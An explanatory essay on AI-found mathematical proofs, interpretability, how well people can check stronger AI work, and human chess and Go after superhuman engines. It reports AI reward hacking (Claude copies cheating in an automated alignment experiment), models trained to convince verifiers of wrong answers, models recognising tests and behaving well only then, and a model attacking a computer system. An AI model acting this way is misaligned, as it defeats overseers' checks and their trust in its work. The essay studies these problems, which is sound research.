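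In July Alpöge announced a counterexample on X, so casually that his post supplied the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

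- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its Jacobian is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that different inputs always give different outputs. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The three formulas then give:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
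- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Working out the Jacobian takes more algebra but no cleverness. Ramos and his colleagues confirmed the example in Isabelle, and others did so in Lean. The example disproves the conjecture for three or more numbers, but the case of two numbers is still open.

Tao published his explanation the next day on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He began with how unlikely the map looks. The Jacobian of a map this complicated could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, and each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He thought a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

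Other people had already worked out a geometric reason for the example, and Tao rewrote it with as few miracles as he could. His version starts with ordinary multiplication. The cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 has the roots 1, 2 and 3, and there are three ways to write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic:

- (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2)

So the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic sends three different inputs to the same output. You can still undo it locally. If you know the linear factor was close to x − 1, and the cubic's roots shift slightly to 1.01, 2 and 2.99, then the linear factor's root must be 1.01. This works as long as the linear factor and the quadratic share no root. Tao adds an equation that guarantees this and also rules out doubling one factor while halving the other.

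That explains everything except the space on which the map acts. A linear polynomial and a quadratic have five coefficients between them, but the counterexample needs three numbers that can each take any value. Tao gets down to three dimensions by adding one more equation, which leaves a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space. There is no obvious reason why polynomials should be able to straighten this shape into ordinary three-dimensional space. They can if the extra equation sets the coefficient of x² in the product to 1, but not if it sets the coefficient of x³ to 1 instead.

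Tao checks the successful case by calculation, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle". Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried another approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They could explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

Mathematicians therefore recovered most of the explanation quickly. A reader of Tao's post can see where the three inputs come from and why they don't contradict the constant Jacobian. No one has found a satisfying reason why the remaining calculation works, but plenty of mathematics done by people also includes a calculation like that.

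### What nine mathematicians took from a disproof

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May with a written argument, so readers had more than a formula to start from. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) gave a shorter proof that they had digested and verified, and all nine wrote comments of their own.

The problem is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős used a square grid. In a grid of whole numbers, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, because 25 is 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, which gives about 6n pairs. A distance of √325 gives more pairs, because 325 is the sum of two squares in three ways. Each point away from the edge then has 24 others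 at that distance, which makes about 12n pairs.

Larger grids allow still better distances, but the improvement is very slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model showed that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements, with as many points as you like, that have at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

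The nine mathematicians' version of the argument generalises the grid.

1. Erdős's method relies on numbers such as 3/5 + (4/5)i, which lie at a distance of exactly 1 from zero. Take a richer number system, in which every member has several coordinates, each of them a point in a plane. Choose it so that very many members are at distance 1 from zero in every coordinate.
2. Collect the members inside a bounded region. Adding one of the special members to any of these gives another member exactly 1 away in every coordinate.
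3. Keep one coordinate and discard the rest. This leaves points in an ordinary plane, still 1 apart.
4. Repeat with larger and larger number systems. The number of special members grows fast enough for the pairs to outnumber the points by a fixed power.

Number theorists had known for decades how to build suitable number systems. The model's argument involved tracking many prime numbers at once, but Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime was enough. The simplified proof gave an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Sawin had found a construction with the exponent 1.014114. The best known upper limit is still 4/3. Nobody had tried to make the earlier exponent large, but such a large improvement is good evidence that Sawin understood the argument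 and wasn't just satisfied that it was correct.

He could also explain why people had missed it. Replacing Erdős's grid with any one of the richer number systems gives the same bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The bound improves only if the systems keep growing. Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

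Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". It showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. But he thought some geometers might be disappointed, because proving Erdős right would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the disproof needed none. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who studied the AI's counterexample could have found it themselves in about the same time, but they had no particular reason to try. She also complained that the AI's paper didn't cite closely related earlier work, which makes it harder to trace where the ideas came from.

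Gowers suggested measuring how hard a proof is to find by the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This length may also indicate how hard the proof is to digest. For this disproof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. Sawin supplied another, about using a sequence of growing number systems. Gowers guessed that the complete list would be fairly short, since many of the ideas were already published. He suspected that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture would need a much longer list.

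If he is right, the unit distance disproof was unlikely to stay opaque for long, and it tells us little about proofs that would need many surprising hints. But, as Tsimerman warned, it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. In July an AI answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's, also with a counterexample. Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes a colleague who took this to mean that people had simply not spent enough time on the question, though the blog's author had once worked hard on it for a week.

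The same post says that OpenAI's Boris Alexeev had a model write out the whole unit distance disproof in Lean. It came to 1.2 million lines, because the model also had to prove a large body of twentieth-century number theory from the axioms. The mathematicians' version is a few pages long, and a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in the subject can follow it. The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to how much there is to understand, so there is some hope that people could understand a proof of 17 million lines.

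### The Riemann proof in its first two weeks

Alpöge released the Riemann proof without a paper that people could read. He first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted he was joking and the actual length was about 60,000. Landymore quotes him as adding, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

He was right. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof. McBurnett puts their version at about 300,000 lines, but the one Rubinstein checked on 26 November had 76,000. At a thousand lines an hour, a person could read the 76,000-line version in two working weeks instead of eight years.

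Explanations followed almost at once. McBurnett lists several that people had published by 30 November:

- Rubinstein's 265-page exposition, which Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote at his direction, and a 45-page outline of the shortened proof
- a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, with Claude drafting, which states exactly which steps it still takes on trust
- an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, with links to the individual lines of Lean code.

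The company Axiom also extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This is an encouraging sign that the proof contains reusable ideas, and being able to use an idea elsewhere is part of understanding it. The extension is weaker evidence that people understand these ideas, because an AI can extend a method too.

None of this necessarily answers Buzzard's complaint that nobody knew why the theorem was true. A 265-page exposition by three AI systems is far easier to read than the code, but somebody still has to read it and find the few ideas on which the rest depends. Adriazola's list of untested steps helps with this by showing readers where his explanation stops. Alpöge, who knows the proof best, thinks the main lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. In his view, "any real difficulty is an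 indication our setup is just dumb at the moment", so he expects a good explanation to need definitions that nobody has written yet.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof.

About a year before the proof appeared, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg was asked about a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that he refused to call it a proof and added, "I just don't care that that exists." His second remark has become hard to defend, because the shortened version and all the expositions began with the kind of code he said he wouldn't care about and could not have been written without it.

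A readable argument can also be worth less than an unreadable one. When Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo hurried out a 940-page proof of his own, written without AI, that readers could follow. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The whole argument turned out to rest on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo had not proved the theorem.

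### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In all three of these cases, people studied the answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford instead tried to learn from the inside of the machine that produced the answers. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025) describes their experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and became much better than any person.

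When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its neural network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for the simplest patterns they could find in these numbers that went with a particular plan, and called each pattern a concept. They first tested the method on concepts that chess players already have names for. When they strengthened one of these patterns inside the network, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, so the patterns evidently affect how it plays.

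They then looked for concepts that had no names. They discarded any that another AI program couldn't learn from examples, and any that already appeared in human games. For each remaining concept, they picked positions that showed it especially clearly and turned them into puzzles.

Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked through three phases.

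1. The player solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero chose.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's calculations.
3. The player solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

All four improved. The paper doesn't say which player got which score.

| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
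| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages come from tests of only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain was one more puzzle solved. Together, the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

In one puzzle, White's natural move is bishop to e3. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, so that Black will push a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's new position weakens the defence of Black's king, and in one line of play this allows White to give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, but after seeing the calculations called AlphaZero's move "clever as it provokes h6". The player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four.

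The teaching failed for another concept, which involved gaining space on the board while having less material than the opponent. One player found AlphaZero's move in one such puzzle before studying the concept but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people are too used to worrying about material and king safety. Some players also mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles but then chose a different one.

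This is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn from inside an opaque solver, because it measured what they could do before and after. But it was very small, the later puzzles may have been easier than the earlier ones, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen at random. Players had already learned from AlphaZero's games without looking inside it, noticing, for instance, that it often advances the pawns at the edges of the board. The experiment can't show how much the concepts added to what players could learn from the games alone.

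The players also gained something more like a skill than an explanation. The concepts still have no names, and the researchers taught them by example to avoid having to put them into words. If understanding an idea means being able both to explain it and to use it elsewhere, the grandmasters showed some ability to use it elsewhere. Their comments suggest that they could explain individual moves, but nobody tested whether they could teach the concept to someone else.

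### Explaining an answer and explaining the solver

Tao explains why the Jacobian map works without mentioning how Fable found it. He didn't need to, because the reasons are facts about polynomials and would be the same if a person had found the map. A complete record of Fable's search might not have helped, since it could have consisted of thousands of failed attempts and a lucky one, with no mention of multiplying a line by a quadratic.

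The unit distance disproof came with some evidence about the search, because the mathematicians could read the reasoning the model wrote down as it worked. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, found that most of it was aimed at building a counterexample. The model ran through ideas from many areas quite fast, then became methodical once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This is useful to somebody looking for the next counterexample, but the record left gaps. The model used a more awkward family of number systems than it had to, and the only clue to why is a line about possible "nuisances" with the simpler family. Gowers raised the more general concern that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step the model writes down.

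Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, is supposed to fill such gaps. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into parts people could understand and to describe how those parts work together. A full account of the mechanisms proved difficult, and on 3 December Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

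Such research is increasingly needed because models are solving more problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. If a model like these had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Shankar might have had much less to read.

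Researchers have done better at translating a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained the important information.

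Using this method, the researchers found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. They had to confirm these findings in other ways, because the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report progress on another tool, which identifies concepts that a model uses partway through its reasoning. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

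So people can sometimes find out what a model was representing at a particular moment, but they are far from being able to follow how it found a difficult proof. Mathematicians can explain a proof without knowing how the model found it. They explained the Jacobian map and the unit distance disproof without using interpretability, and further setbacks in interpretability research wouldn't stop them from explaining the Riemann proof. AI safety work, however, often depends on understanding the model itself. When a model attacks somebody's computer system, which Lindsey says has happened, it may be clear what the model did, but investigators also need to know why, and they can learn that only by studying the model.

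### When machines explain as well

AI did much of the explaining in these cases. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, and AI systems wrote most of the text that people are using to understand it. Tao used a chatbot to talk through the Jacobian map and confirm some of his calculations. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Fable 5.2 build an illustrated website that starts with a sum the reader could do by hand and works up to a chapter on the proof.

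Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", but it could improve. If an AI could reliably supply, on the same day as a proof, the kind of picture that Tao supplied for the Jacobian map, few proofs would remain opaque. People who object to machine solutions only because nobody understands them would then have no objection.

It would also take away the job that many people have proposed for mathematicians in place of proving theorems. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett discusses, compare theorems to gold in a city that uses gold as money. When strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone, gold becomes plentiful and can no longer serve as currency. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to earn recognition for exposition, teaching and synthesis instead. But they also imagine AI agents that turn a vast library of machine-made mathematics into something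 people can follow. Those agents would make explanations plentiful too, so explaining mathematics would stop earning recognition for the same reason that proving theorems would.

Etingof and Gerovitch tell young mathematicians, "There is no race with AI to win." That may reassure someone who mainly wants to understand mathematics and would welcome a better teacher, but it offers less to the problem solvers Gowers describes. After losing a problem to a machine, some of them might have been content to work out why its proof is true, which is also a hard puzzle. But with the Riemann proof, anyone who hoped to write the first long explanation had ten days at most and was competing with Claude, Codex and Gemini.

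## Whether checking reaches problems outside mathematics

Lean can settle whether a proof is correct, but no program can settle whether a new drug works or whether a plan will make AI safe. For those, people rely on tests that miss some kinds of mistake. The more a test can miss, the riskier it is to accept an answer that nobody understands.

### From software to safety plans

Software comes closest to mathematics, because a programmer can write an exact specification of what a program must do and then prove that the program does it. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that AI has greatly reduced the effort such proofs take. AI put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper into Lean in 17 hours. Using a rule of thumb from 2005, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. He suggests proving properties of security policies, critical algorithms and smart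 contracts, which are programs that pay out money automatically.

Suppose a company asks an AI for a smart contract that can never pay out more than a million dollars. A contract that never pays anyone would meet that requirement, and it could come with a valid proof. The University of Waterloo's programming course slides, *W13 Review*, include the warning "You can only verify what you have specified." The company can add a rule about when the contract must pay, but only if it thinks of that rule. Mathematicians can also misstate a theorem, but theorems are usually short, while a company may have hundreds of unlisted requirements for its software. A reader of Cook's post notes that proofs that are easy to produce should help, because people can try one specification after another.

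Most software has no proof of correctness, so programmers test it on examples. The Waterloo slides show a program with a section that runs only if a scrambled version of the input equals 10. If the scrambled value can be any of 4 billion numbers, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching that section. An opaque program could pass all million tests and still do something disastrous there. A programmer who could read the code would at least see that the section existed.

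Researchers check a drug by experiment. Suppose an AI designs a pill for high blood pressure, nobody knows how it works, and it does well in a trial of 2,000 people. If the pill causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial of that size has an 82% chance of including no cases, and about a hundred people will be harmed once a million have taken it. A chemist who understood the drug might have known to check patients for liver damage.

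Experiments can also measure the wrong thing. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) describes looking up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and finding one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. He thinks one of them rests on a false assumption, apparently that the chemicals have been reabsorbed once they have left the gap between the cells. Repeating either experiment would give the same figure again, so repetition wouldn't reveal the false assumption, but somebody who understood the experiment could find it.

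Some answers can be tested only by trying them. A government that changes its pension system may wait thirty years to find out whether the change worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that a plan for making AI safe is even harder to test, because trying it may be dangerous. The paper is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers can't put a powerful new model where it could cause serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of its honesty, and judge how much that evidence shows.

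Such evidence can look much stronger than it is. If ten papers each give an independent reason to think a model is safe, the case is good. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may be worth little more than one. Similarly, several proof checkers with a shared bug give little more protection than one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light, and later experiments corrected them, but Bowkis and colleagues fear that a mistake about a powerful AI would come to light only after its release.

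Anthropic has already seen a promising safety result fail to carry over. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for better ways for a weak AI model to teach a strong one. The weak model stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems, the method produced no statistically significant improvement.

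Some of the copies had also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to always choose that answer. Anthropic's staff caught this because they could see what the method did.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, had better results. It reports that Claude found methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best of these methods also worked on tests that Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much better evidence than one high score, but Anthropic describes such tests as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

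### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many people hope that AI will do much of the research needed to make later AI safe. That plan works best if people can judge research they could not have produced. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, was hopeful partly because he thought evaluating work is easier than producing it. He called this "a very general principle that holds across many domains" and thought it was true of alignment research too.

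In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the safety researcher Paul Christiano says that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A homeowner who can't mend a roof can still tell whether it leaks. Engineers can measure the capacity of a new battery in a day, even if their colleagues spent years developing it.

Christiano's argument depends on alignment research being enough like other research. The best objection is that in other fields, people can often find out whether something works by using it. Engineers judge batteries well partly because a bad battery soon runs flat, and then they try again. Christiano partly agrees, since companies could build useful AI products without solving alignment and might not be forced to solve it until it was too late. He therefore expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful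 reasoning for some of the biggest questions, but he thinks they can still learn a lot from experiments and failures along the way.

He was replying to Yudkowsky, who argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people could not check the outputs that matter most. Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. People don't know how to do this themselves, so an AI's plan for it would have to use facts about the world that they don't know, and they could not work out all its effects in advance. He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the complete design of an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

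People who don't understand how a cooling machine works could still switch it on and feel the cold air. This would show that the machine worked, though not whether the gas inside was poisonous. But people can't test a plan this way if they can carry it out only once.

Yudkowsky's key premise is that safety depends on one enormous "pivotal act", and Christiano rejects it. He thinks AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risks convincingly. People could check at least some of that work piece by piece. If only a pivotal act would be enough, Yudkowsky's argument is very hard to answer.

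John Wentworth, another safety researcher, doubts that checking is easy even for household goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it closely, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed. He and Christiano once debated single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow cold air at the buyer but also push air out of the room through the hose, so warm air leaks in to replace it. Someone who tests one in a shop by holding out a hand will feel the cold air and be satisfied, without noticing the warm air leaking in.

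Wentworth's key premise is that people can't check for a fault if they don't know what to look for. He expects the same problem in alignment research, because people don't understand what they need well enough to ask an AI for it. Sometimes people can't find the fault even after something has failed. An example in the comments is a product that works only if 100 people all do their jobs correctly. If it fails, the person who made one small connector may never learn whether the connector caused the failure.

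One reader replied that people gain enormously from relying on others anyway. A shopper who could never build a fridge is much better off with a mediocre one than with none, and it hardly matters that a month of research would have found a better one. This is a good reply for fridges, where a hidden fault usually wastes some electricity, but it is much weaker for a safety plan, where one hidden fault could be catastrophic even if the rest of the plan was better than anything people could have written.

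Computer science gives some support both to the view that checking is easier than finding an answer and to the view that it can be harder. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. On the other hand, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop.

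Another of Wentworth's readers says, in response to examples like Turing's, that a reviewer who can't follow a piece of code can send it back and ask for a simpler version. The reader admits that this doesn't help when the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something.

Asking an AI to look for mistakes only partly solves the problem. The commenter with the nerve-cell example says he can usually confirm an omission that a model finds in a paper, but can't confirm a model's claim that nothing is missing. The same difference exists between a working exam timetable, which anyone can check, and a claim that no working timetable exists.

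Carlsmith thinks that whether checking works outside mathematics depends on the kind of research. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could judge it by its mathematics and its predictions. Carlsmith expects more trouble with work that resembles philosophy or futurism, where neither proofs nor experiments help much and people have a worse record. If he is right, Christiano's claim holds for much of alignment research, and Wentworth's objection applies mainly to the rest. The objection would still be serious if the rest included the decision whether to release a model.

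### How well people judge stronger models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment on how training affects people's ability to check an AI's work. The researchers gave a model school-level maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

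In OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each of a model's mathematical solutions was correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training, and made nearly twice as many errors on those from the most heavily trained version. The mathematics was no harder, but the training had not rewarded the model for writing clearly.

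Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for clarity as well, using a large model (the prover) and a much smaller one (the verifier).

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
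3. The researchers train the verifier again, with the prover's new solutions among its examples, and repeat the process.

By the end of this training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as they had judged the model's work beforehand, and the model solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss researchers call the legibility tax. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

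The experiment showed that a model can learn to write for a weaker reader, and that what helps a small AI can also help a person. But the training needed an answer key to tell the helpful solutions from the sneaky ones, and nobody has an answer key for an open problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid the loss of accuracy that can come with clearer writing, using one model to get the answer right and a second to translate its solution into a form that is easy to check. This made solutions clearer without reducing accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured how much it helps people.

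Another approach is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The questions were about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, that most people know little about. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again.

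| Who judged, and how | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People who heard from a single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people who read a debate and took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The single adviser argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, right or wrong. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but most of the other AI judges didn't gain much either.

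Reading a debate clearly helped people, while hearing from one confident AI did not. Even so, people who had read a debate were still wrong on more than 40% of questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. That accuracy may be good enough to improve an AI's training, where many small corrections add up, but it is far too low for approving a single important plan.

AI can also help by pointing out flaws. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's criticisms. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that, in earlier research, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. So people's ability to keep up may depend on whether models become better critics faster than their answers become harder to criticise.

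*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people given this kind of help may repeat the AI's mistakes, so that their approval adds nothing. It cites research in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. Most of these methods are still experimental. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like debate in production to supervise models that may be more capable than their supervisors.

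### When understanding is part of the check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) offers a useful standard for relying on an answer without understanding it. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a mistake, whatever the AI says. Asking the AI to explain itself isn't such a check, though it may help someone decide what to check next.

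Their example is a conference schedule. Suppose it has to meet 1,000 requirements about speakers and rooms, and it breaks one of them. An organiser who checks 100 requirements at random will miss the problem nine times out of ten. More checks would help, but each one is another chance to make a mistake. If she wrongly sees a clash once in every 200 checks, she has about a 39% chance of rejecting a perfect schedule after 100 checks. She can work out these odds, though, and use them to decide how much to check.

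By this standard, people can safely rely on an opaque schedule if a computer has checked every requirement, or on an opaque program if it has a proof, provided they are confident they asked for the right things. They can also use some answers that have only passed experiments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Trials can put rough limits on a drug's risks, and doctors can stop prescribing it if something goes wrong. Opaque software that has only passed tests is fine for planning a wedding but not for controlling a car's brakes, because a brake failure can't be undone.

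Nobody knows how likely a safety plan's honesty tests are to expose a model that is hiding its aims. Checking the plan therefore requires someone who understands it well enough to judge whether the tests measure the right thing and whether separate pieces of evidence share a mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues give a small example of the kind of mistake a reviewer would need to find. An AI researcher might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model could learn from the filename that it was being tested. It might then behave perfectly, and the results would look excellent. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect training to make such mistakes harder to find, because an AI rewarded for human approval learns to avoid only the errors that reviewers notice.

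Anthropic says it can still work out what its AI researchers have done and why. It warns that this may not last, and that the AI researchers' ideas could become an "alien science" that people struggle to check. A company might then have to decide whether to release a model that had passed its tests, when nobody could judge whether those tests were relevant.

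## Whether people go on solving once machines are better

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. A free program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone alive. People kept playing anyway. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025.

Those figures count accounts, and many belong to people who played only a couple of times. The site also grew for reasons unrelated to Deep Blue, such as the 2020 lockdowns and a hit television drama about a chess prodigy. So the figures don't show that strong machines made chess more attractive. But chess would have shrunk by now if people gave up a puzzle whenever a machine could do it better.

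Chess players keep computers out of their contests. Someone who consults a phone during a tournament game loses the game and may lose her career. In correspondence chess, however, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation lets them use computers. At the top level, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

### Go after AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with South Korea's Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason.

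Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, a newer program, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. Ke Jie kept competing and reached the final of a major international tournament in early 2025.

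The two champions responded differently to the same machines, but neither had any hope of catching up. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives the Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. No person has been rated above 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. With that gap, the best human player should expect to win about one game in 1,600. Yet people still play each other, and the study's records since 2016 include 31,559 games among 1,852 human players. The paper calls AI a boon to Go because Lee's defeat made the game famous and the programs proved to be excellent teachers.

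There is good evidence that the machines teach well. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which the quality of Go players' moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program of AlphaGo's type came out. Quality then rose by half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off at about two points above the old standard. Younger players improved much more than older ones. Korean players doing military service couldn't use the new software and did not improve significantly, while their colleagues outside the army did. The improvement therefore probably came from the software rather than the excitement around AlphaGo.

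The largest study of this kind, published by Minkyu Shin and colleagues in PNAS in 2023, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better moves and more often made moves nobody had made before. New moves also became more likely to be good.

Many of the players may have been copying AI rather than becoming more creative. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched an AI's choices much more often since 2017. Copied moves can still be new to human Go. In its second game against Lee, for example, AlphaGo played a famous move that it gave a human player a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. A professional who copied such a move a week later would be playing something new for a human.

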